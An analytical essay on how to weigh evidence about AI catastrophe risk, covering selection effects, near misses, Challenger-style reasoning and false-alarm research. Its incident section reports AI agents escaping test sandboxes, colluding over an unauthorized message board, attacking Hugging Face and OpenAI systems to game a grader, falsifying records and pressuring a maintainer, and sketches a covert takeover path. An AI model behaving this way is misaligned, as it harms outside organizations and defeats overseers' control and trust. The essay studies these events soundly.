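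Adrian Kent, the physicist who had criticized the collider calculations, found what he called a fundamental error in Tegmark and Bostrom's equation. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting the next 4.6 billion years is the same whether it formed early or late. Kent argues in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the rate then cannot be inferred from the date. The equation works only if disasters that occur before a planet exists can prevent it from forming, and an asteroid strike cannot do that. Kent's objection has less force against vacuum decay, the scenario that set Tegmark and Bostrom's limit. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and permanently ruin whole regions.

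They had also used the limit to argue that the yearly risk from particle colliders was below one in a trillion, assuming that nature produces equivalent collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do. Kent pointed out that the physicists who supplied this figure could guarantee only a factor of ten under cautious assumptions.

Thomas objects that the correction was unnecessary. If we count the 13.7 billion years that our part of space has survived as ordinary evidence, we can rule out, at the 95% level, an average gap between disasters of less than about 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, which sets survival aside, gives a weaker bound of 2.5 billion years at the same level.

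Neither calculation applies to AI. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limits do not generally cover disasters that become possible only once people develop a technology. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among the threats to humanity but add that deep history seldom reveals much about man-made ones.

### Catastrophes that leave witnesses

Even if readers reject Thomas's argument, the shadow applies only to extinction. If humanity is certain to survive a disaster, Q is 1 and the formula gives a factor of 1, which means no underestimate. An AI-designed pathogen that killed a tenth of the world's population would leave billions of people to record it, and many forms of lasting loss of control would leave people alive to notice. The absence of such events since 2019 is therefore ordinary evidence, and no selection effect weakens it.

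Most warnings about AI include some harms that would leave survivors to observe them. Shlegeris, for instance, warned that by November 2027 AI might kill or enslave his readers, but also that it might cause major wars or the release of biological weapons. If none of this has happened by then, a defender could argue that the absence of extinction is not evidence against the warning, because nobody would have survived to observe extinction. The absence of major wars and epidemics would still count against the warning.

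## Incidents short of catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has occurred, but there were several near misses in 2025 and 2026. These incidents resembled the start of a catastrophe but ended with limited harm.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The first major case involved people misusing AI. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a spying operation that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers tricked Claude into trying to break into about thirty companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not exist.

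In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. During the test, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, though nobody had ordered them to. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorized message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster before the company noticed on July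 19.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automated grader to check their methods. So they searched Hugging Face for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

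The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They examined only part of the incident, mostly the week from July 7 to 13. They also used one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyze the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. According to Platformer, they acknowledged that they "cannot rule out" that the model lied to them.

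OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

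The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behavior in its own work. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in late July. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters, as was common practice in such tests.

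On September 16, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported six more incidents in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Four days later, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. On October 20, about 40 agents run by the research firm Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's live website. The firm had given them an impossible task and told them never to stop, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026). Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

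California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state attorney general alleges the company lost control of its agents in at least 80 incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but had never run them.

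Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been. METR had documented 44 when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The security company Manifold lists 59 between July 2025 and September 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 a day in the month to August 7, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. These counts differ so much that they must be based on different definitions of an incident.

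The public also learns of incidents late. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median delay on Manifold's list was 70 days, so the public record for October and November 2026 is probably incomplete. Anthropic's earliest breaches happened in April, but it didn't find them until July, and the two victims it had reached by then had noticed nothing. A catastrophe could hardly go unnoticed, so we can be much surer that none has happened than that a given month had no incidents.

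### How a near miss changes the odds

A near miss supports a warning only if it was more likely under the warning than under the skeptical view. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a worried forecaster and two skeptics had each written down probabilities for how the year might go. In this example, a near miss means that AI agents escape their operators' control and attack an outside organization but do limited harm. The probabilities are invented.

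| Outcome for the year | Worried forecaster | Skeptic who expects obedient AI | Skeptic who expects unreliable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither near miss nor catastrophe | 35% | 80% | 40% |
| Near miss, no catastrophe | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 0% | 0% |

A reader who starts at even odds between the worried forecaster and the first skeptic should move to 75% for the worried forecaster after a near miss, because the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3. If the year had passed without a near miss, the reader should have dropped to 30%. By the conservation of expected evidence, anyone who accepts the rise must also accept the fall.

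The second skeptic thinks that AI agents are badly made and will often get out of control, but can't cause a catastrophe. This skeptic and the worried forecaster both gave the near miss a 60% chance, so it doesn't help us decide between them. The attack on Hugging Face therefore counts heavily against people who thought that AI does what its makers want, but hardly at all against people who always considered it unreliable.

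Both sides can say afterward that they expected this sort of thing unless their forecasts were written down beforehand, like those the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2023. A critic who said in 2025 that AI systems were easy to control can't fairly switch to the second skeptic's column after July 2026. A worried person can fairly claim the full likelihood ratio of 3 only if they said before the event that agents would probably break out.

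How the incidents ended is evidence too. Suppose that California's figure of 80 is right, and that each loss of control had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe. If that chance was 5%, the probability that all 80 would end without catastrophe was less than 2%. If it was 1%, the probability was 45%. The list of OpenAI's losses of control is therefore evidence that losing control of 2026's agents seldom leads to disaster. This inference is rough, because the incidents had common causes and some were much more serious than others. It also doesn't show how often a more capable agent's escape would end harmlessly.

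### Exceeding instructions and causing extinction

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, drew a graver conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compared the attack with typical cases of cheating from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its work would pass, and wrote that by comparison it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

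Cotra meant the 50% as a measure of how far AI behavior had moved, not as a probability. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company. She thought they would probably be capable of it within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its work, until governments and armies depended on systems the agents controlled. She gave no date for these later steps.

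"More than 50% of the way" is hard to evaluate, because nobody knows where the end is or whether the remaining steps are harder than the first ones. One reader of the post listed possible means of takeover, including a robot coup and a biological weapon, and thought most would not be available within six months. Cotra's forecast for February is more useful because it has a date. But it concerns agents that hide, and she warns that future agents could conceal the evidence better. If nobody has found a hidden group of agents by the end of February, that will be reassuring only to the extent that somebody competent has looked for one.

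Cotra also lists five things she got wrong before the investigation. For example, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had created several others. She already expected very rapid progress, yet the incident was worse than she had thought likely. That is a reason to take more alarming views seriously, but it also means that she had not predicted what happened.

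The evidence that agents exceed their instructions is strong. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined it, though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct that AISI found "genie behavior". These incidents revive part of the old fear that a machine would follow a request literally, with disastrous results, at least for agents with few safeguards and a task they can't complete. The good conduct of chatbots had seemed to put that fear to rest.

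The evidence about motives is mixed. In its cases, Anthropic saw no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". A Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the July attack concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The agents intended these to fool the grader, but the same technique could mislead people reading the transcripts.

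Other agents refused to take part, and one of Anthropic's models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. The theory that every capable AI secretly wants power does not predict these refusals well. But the refusals offer little reassurance if one group of willing agents is enough to do the damage.

None of the incidents is direct evidence that AI could kill everyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need some way to annihilate the whole species, and that he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how it could. He accepts that AI already causes harm and poses many real risks. Stealing passwords is still as far from causing human extinction as it was before July 2026. Defenders of the warnings can answer that a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without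 knowing how. The comparison helps them only if the machine would be that much stronger and the contest that one-sided, which Marcus disputes. His objection also has less force against warnings of a lasting loss of control, since Cotra at least outlines how that might happen.

The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares the summer's disclosures to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can expect an infestation. The comparison is partly apt, since companies that looked for further incidents found them. The article mainly targets critics who dismiss talk of dangerous AI as marketing, or what the computer scientist Cal Newport calls "doom trolling". The incidents are good evidence against these critics, because outside researchers exposed several of them and the affair has brought OpenAI a lawsuit and interrupted its training. But even many such incidents don't amount to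 a catastrophe, and much of The Nation's case for regulation doesn't depend on a risk of extinction either. It points out that malicious people could direct a similar swarm of agents at government websites or water plants.

An October 2026 essay in Prospect makes nearly the same point from the other side of the argument. It describes several risks as real and already visible, including job losses, polluted information and the power of a few companies, none of which depends on AI eliminating humanity. It quotes the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's complaint that rules built around "a future fantasy" neglect the technology we already have. On this view, the July attack is a reason to regulate OpenAI rather than to plan for human extinction.

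Prospect attributes the danger of internet disruption to "malign actors", but no malign actor directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. AISI concluded that harm may now come from capable agents inside research organizations as well as from deliberate misuse of public models. Even if the extinction scenario is still a future fantasy, AI has already acted against its operators' wishes.

### How people misread near misses

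People often take a near miss as reassurance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants operating a simulated Mars rover to decide whether to drive on through a forecast dust storm that might wreck it or stop and wait. Participants who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were much more willing to drive on. Since the participants knew the odds of damage, the earlier escapes should not have changed their choice. Dillon and Tinsley attributed the difference to how dangerous the storm felt, not to a new estimate of the odds.

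The two researchers also had students, NASA staff and contractors rate a fictional manager who had cut corners to launch a spacecraft on time. They gave similar ratings whether the mission succeeded outright or was saved by luck, and much lower ones if it failed, though the manager made the same decisions in every version.

Dillon and Tinsley, working with Matthew Cronin, later found the same pattern with hurricanes. In their 2011 paper, people who read that a house had escaped earlier storms by chance were less likely to buy flood insurance, and the effect also appeared among people with a special interest in risk. In a 2012 paper, the three found that people took fewer precautions after reading about a disaster that did not happen, but became more careful if the account stressed how close it had come to happening.

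These were hypothetical decisions about storms and spacecraft, so they don't show how the public has judged the AI incidents of 2026. But they suggest that the wording of a report may influence readers more than it should. "No customer data was affected" and "a maintainer happened to notice" could both describe the same near miss. AISI used the second kind of wording when it wrote that, in several cases, "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

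### Feynman on the Challenger disaster

NASA made the same mistake with the space shuttle. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

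All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster returned safely, but that record barely helps to choose between the engineers' and the managers' estimates of the risk. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' estimate a 44% chance of being right after those flights.

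The damage on some of those flights was much more informative. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints, although the design allowed for no erosion. NASA's managers reasoned that the shuttle had flown safely with eroded rings before and could do so again. When one ring eroded a third of the way through, they described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the erosion was a sign that something was wrong and that nobody understood it. He compared the managers' reasoning to Russian roulette, where a first shot that gets off safely is "little comfort for the next".

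AISI describes a similar error of its own. It had judged the risk of giving earlier models internet access acceptable, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team had seen an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. In early July, after agents had overloaded part of its research network, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing. But by its account, the leaders who handled that outage did not know what the agents had been doing, so poor communication may explain more of OpenAI's failure than false confidence does.

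The near misses have prompted some precautions. On October 20, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that go out of control (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

The Challenger investigation also shows why people worried about a danger have to count the cases in which nothing went wrong. On the night before the launch, engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen the rings, since the forecast was for about 30°F, more than 20 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Those who discussed the danger looked only at the flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission later added the undamaged flights, nearly all of which had taken place in warm weather, and this revealed the pattern. All four launches at 63°F or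 below had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

An assessment of AI risk should therefore count the attack on Hugging Face as well as the seven years without catastrophe and the runs in which nothing went wrong. Together, they help show which models and conditions are more dangerous. In AISI's tests, unauthorized actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in none of the 44 with five other models. Anthropic found breaches in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. On OpenAI's test, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 (of 898) that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI also found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold.

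The danger in 2026 was greatest when a strong model faced an impossible task without its usual safeguards. If a company repeats those conditions with a much stronger model, it will have no earlier safe runs under similar conditions to rely on, just as NASA had none before the cold launch.

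## What a failed warning says about the person who gave it

Most people who hear warnings about AI can't check the technical claims themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the person making them, as NASA's managers did with the engineers who warned them the night before the Challenger launch. The most obvious evidence is how that person's earlier warnings turned out.

### What one false alarm should cost

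Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is as likely to be reliable as unreliable. If the forecaster is reliable, events happen as often as the forecaster says they will. If not, the forecaster exaggerates tenfold, so a stated 90% really means 9%. When the forecaster gives a harm the probability s and it doesn't occur, the reader should multiply the odds of reliability by:

(1 − s) ÷ (1 − s ÷ 10)

The same forecaster also gives another event a 40% chance. If the forecaster is reliable, 40% is right, but if the forecaster exaggerates, the right figure is 4%. A reader with no other information would start halfway between the two, at 22%. The table shows how one false alarm should change the reader's beliefs about the forecaster's reliability and the chance of this event.

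| Probability stated in the failed warning | Trust in the forecaster | Belief in the other event |
|---|---|---|
| No warning yet | 50% | 22.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 34% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 45% | 20.2% |
| 5% | 49% | 21.6% |

If a forecaster gives a harm a 90% chance and it doesn't occur, readers should lose most of their trust in the forecaster and cut their belief in the other event by about two thirds. A failed 5% warning should barely change either, because the forecaster had said the harm probably wouldn't occur. Critics who ask only whether the harm occurred treat both failures alike.

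A failed warning is a reason to doubt another claim by the same person only if the same habit of exaggeration produced both. Someone who was wrong about when general AI would arrive may still be a good judge of computer security. The person's record also matters less when there is other evidence. Several people who helped withhold GPT-2 now run Anthropic, and a reader may discount the company's figures on Claude Mythos for that reason. But that is no reason to doubt the software maintainers outside Anthropic who noticed that AI had become much better at finding bugs.

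### When a low probability is enough

A warning can deserve action even if it will probably turn out to be a false alarm. Suppose a town can spend an amount C on a precaution that would prevent a loss L, and the chance of the disaster is p. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, while the precaution costs C whatever happens. The precaution therefore pays when p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C ÷ L

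If the precaution costs $5,000 and would prevent a loss of $100,000, the threshold is 5%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated source warns the town each time the chance reaches 5%. On average, 19 of every 20 warnings will come to nothing, and more likely than not, the first 13 all will. By the 5% standard used earlier, the town would need 59 failures in a row before it could reject the source's figure. Many residents would decide that the source was unreliable long before then.

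This is how James Koppel, who signed the pause letter, could think a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough to stop. If the loss is everyone's life, even a very expensive precaution has a low threshold. But L is only the loss that the precaution would avoid. If a pause would remove a tenth of the danger, the threshold is ten times as high. C must also include any benefits the pause would delay. Calling the loss infinite doesn't avoid the calculation, because the threshold would then be zero and people would have to act on every warning of extinction, including a warning that the precaution itself might cause it.

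### Do accurate forecasters see further ahead?

Checking who has been right about the recent past might show whom to trust about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

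Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025, when the institute scored them for *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, as the institute lists them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

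| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each outcome was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favor. But all four outcomes depended on the same progress in AI, as Amodei's warnings did, so the true factor is much closer to the ratio for a single question.

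The experts were the more worried group, and their better forecasts of AI progress are not enough reason to trust them more about extinction. They did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

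The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so good short-range forecasters have so far been neither more nor less worried about extinction than poor ones. The test covers only three years and a few dozen questions, so it can't rule out that short-run accuracy carries over to long-run forecasts. The next large group of answers is due in 2030. But the results so far give little reason to reject someone's view of the coming century because they missed a forecast for 2025, or to treat them as an authority on 2100 because they forecast 2025 well.

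In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. A critic who predicts every year that AI will cause no catastrophe benefits in the same way. If the true risk were 1% a year, that critic would be right 99 years in 100. Until a catastrophe occurred, the critic would also score slightly better than a forecaster who correctly put the risk at 1%.

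### Yudkowsky's record

The best-known argument based on a forecaster's track record concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began saying publicly in 2022 that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In reply, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which urged people to study Yudkowsky's arguments but to give his probabilities no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

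Garfinkel's two clearest examples are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he apparently believed his small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also cites a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement creating an AI that would rewrite its own code and rapidly transform the world. AI has since advanced through huge amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had said Yudkowsky underrated. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps.

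Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked", and selecting them this way limits what they can show. A critic could still collect five failures from someone who made 50 bold predictions and got 90% of them right. But the nanotechnology case deserves more weight than a random youthful mistake, because Yudkowsky was predicting then, as he does now about AI, that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone.

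Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that most people with cleaner track records have them because they never made any big claims, and that Yudkowsky had seen the importance of AI risk long before others did. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but proposed correcting for that and still giving his worldview a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker need not be a good judge of probabilities. He later added that, similarly, the first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

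Ngo thought exact probabilities seldom affect a decision. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied with the example of someone deciding whether to pay for work against pandemics that could end humanity. That work matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, but in more than half of futures if the chance is below 50%.

In later comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his main conclusion, because he never worked out how to weigh Yudkowsky's failures against his long study of the subject. He still thought the record suggested a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. That is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but not to dismiss the danger, and Garfinkel didn't dismiss it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this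 century in the low to middle single digits and noted that many other experts were very concerned. But their agreement is further evidence only to the extent that they reached it independently, and Garfinkel suspected that many people had simply adopted Yudkowsky's view.

### Coffee, weapons and the choice of comparison

Some critics go further and count the failed warnings of other people, about other things, against AI warnings. One writer in Palladium, for instance, says that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". Because these fears spread in similar ways, the writer suspects that something besides evidence produces them.

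Palladium's own account of the history complicates the idea that people panic about every new technology. It finds no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would end civilization, and none when trains and electric light changed daily life after the 1860s. The fear spread only after the First World War, in which machine guns and other industrial weapons killed soldiers on a huge scale. People were right to infer that later weapons would be worse, even if civilization survived them.

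The comparison also rests on very few cases. Palladium lists four fears besides AI, and at least two of them are not yet false alarms, because a nuclear war could still happen and the climate is still warming. Even if all four had failed, we could rule out only a chance above 53% that the next such prediction would come true, at the 95% confidence level. Four failures would therefore count against a warning that catastrophe was nearly certain, but they would be consistent with a warning that gave it a 10% chance.

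In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a similar argument, that AI will be fine because kings and others once warned against coffee, which turned out to be fine. He replied that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asked what made AI more like coffee than like those. He wrote that plenty of prophecies of mass death came true, including some about the Second World War and AIDS.

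Neither Alexander's examples nor the alarm over coffee shows whether AI is dangerous, because the answer depends on which set of earlier warnings, or reference class, a writer chooses. AI fits among novelties that alarmed the authorities, as coffee did, and among machines whose own engineers were afraid of them, as the space shuttle's were. It also fits among the many dangers publicized by people who stood to gain if others believed them, which most readers have learned to view with suspicion. A writer who knows how the earlier cases ended can choose a class that gives almost any answer.

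A fair comparison with past warnings starts with why each one proved right or wrong. Coffee was harmless because of what it does in the body, which has no bearing on AI. Predictions of worldwide famine in the 1970s failed largely because farmers learned to grow much more food, which raises the question of whether people could adapt as quickly to machines that were trying to outwit them. A fair comparison also requires choosing which kind of warnings to include before counting successes and failures, and leaving out those whose predicted time frames haven't ended.

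The Dossier also applies the reference class to individuals. It points out that Bill McKibben, who wrote a founding book of the climate movement in 1989, signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. It says that the disasters climate alarmists predicted didn't happen by the dates they gave, but it doesn't cite a failed date of McKibben's. Such a failure would matter little here anyway, because few people rely on McKibben's word for what AI can do.

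If the critics are right that 19 in 20 alarms about new technology turn out to be false, a reader who knew nothing else about AI should give an alarm about it a 5% chance of being right. Whether that chance justifies a precaution depends on the precaution's drawbacks and what it would prevent.

### How audiences respond to false alarms

The boy who cried wolf was lying, so the villagers had good reason to stop believing him. Weather forecasters' warnings are honest but often wrong, so researchers have used them to study whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of tornado warnings in the United States over a five-year period were false alarms.

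*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did after a warning, so they inferred from the casualties that people had stopped responding.

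Trainor and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews about 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of each event. Their results imply that when a county's share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, a household's odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and its odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

Yet the residents hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a 10-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. A person's own impression of the frequency did not predict whether they acted. If people don't know that their local warnings often fail, it is unclear how the failures could discourage them from acting. The counties may have differed in some other way that affected behavior. Only 11% of the sampled households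 took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution. They also cite earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no cry-wolf effect.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) avoids the problem of differences between counties by using an experiment, in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. A computer advised the participants, and the researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before it recommended salt. With a 20% threshold, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt, or 64%, were false alarms. With a 40% threshold, only 53% were, but a participant who always followed the advice would have ended with nothing instead of $15,000.

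InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included* reports that the cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of a freeze helped more. They made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice. People who are told there is a 25% chance of a freeze have less reason to feel deceived when it doesn't come than people who were only told to salt the roads.

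The evidence for a cry-wolf effect is mixed but fairly good, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence supports critics such as Marcus, who fear that exaggerated warnings will leave the public unwilling to listen later. However, an audience's loss of trust in warnings does not make the danger any less likely.

### A harm that can happen only once

These findings carry over to AI only in part. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, which regularly reminds people why the warnings exist. If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to credit the person who gave it, so the public will see only false alarms and near misses. The public also hears AI warnings from many people at once and may blame all of them for one person's mistake. Finally, taking shelter for half an hour is much easier than changing how an industry develops its products.

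A closer comparison may be Carnation, a small town in Washington State below a dam. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the town's warning system kept sounding by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site in the hills and waited, but found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew this was probably the wrong decision. The false alarms could change what residents would do even if they had never seen the dam fail.

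A person deciding whether to give a warning should therefore count lost trust as a cost. If a false alarm would cause an expected later loss of D, the warning is worth giving when p × L is greater than C + (1 − p) × D, which gives a new threshold:

p > (C + D) ÷ (L + D)

Suppose the threshold would be 5% if false alarms did not weaken later warnings. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a real catastrophe later, and that a false alarm now would lower the chance of preventing it by 20 percentage points. D is then 2% of L, and the threshold rises to 6.9%. With these invented numbers, the fear of crying wolf is a reason to hold back the weakest warnings, but not to wait until danger is probable. If one false alarm would make the public ignore every later warning, the threshold would rise to about 14%.

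A failed warning can do harm besides reducing trust in the person who gave it. Clark suspects that OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 encouraged others to copy the model. In Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn, the alarmists are wrong early on about trucks and drones, so no one listens to them when the real danger comes. Though fictional, the story shows why someone worried about a single distant disaster should be careful about predicting smaller ones.

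### The reward for being vague

The easiest way to avoid a false alarm is to give no date. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster publishes ten separate one-year warnings, each with a 20% probability. About eight will fail, and there is an 11% chance that all ten will. A rival who spends the same decade saying that AI "may eventually" destroy humanity tells readers far less but will have no failures, so readers who only count failures will trust the rival more.

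Critics may be able to quote Shlegeris's warning against him in November 2027, but they won't be able to do that to someone who said only that the danger was profound. The Dossier complains that a "sufficiently frightening and sufficiently distant prediction" can sustain a political program indefinitely. The complaint is fair, but critics who mock every date that passes, whatever probability the forecaster gave it, teach forecasters to stop giving dates.

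Readers can reverse this incentive by scoring forecasts against their stated probabilities. In the model with a reliable and an exaggerating forecaster, an undated warning leaves the reader's trust at 50% however many years pass. If two of the ten dated warnings come true, trust should rise from 50% to about 95%, because a forecaster who exaggerated tenfold would very rarely have been right twice.

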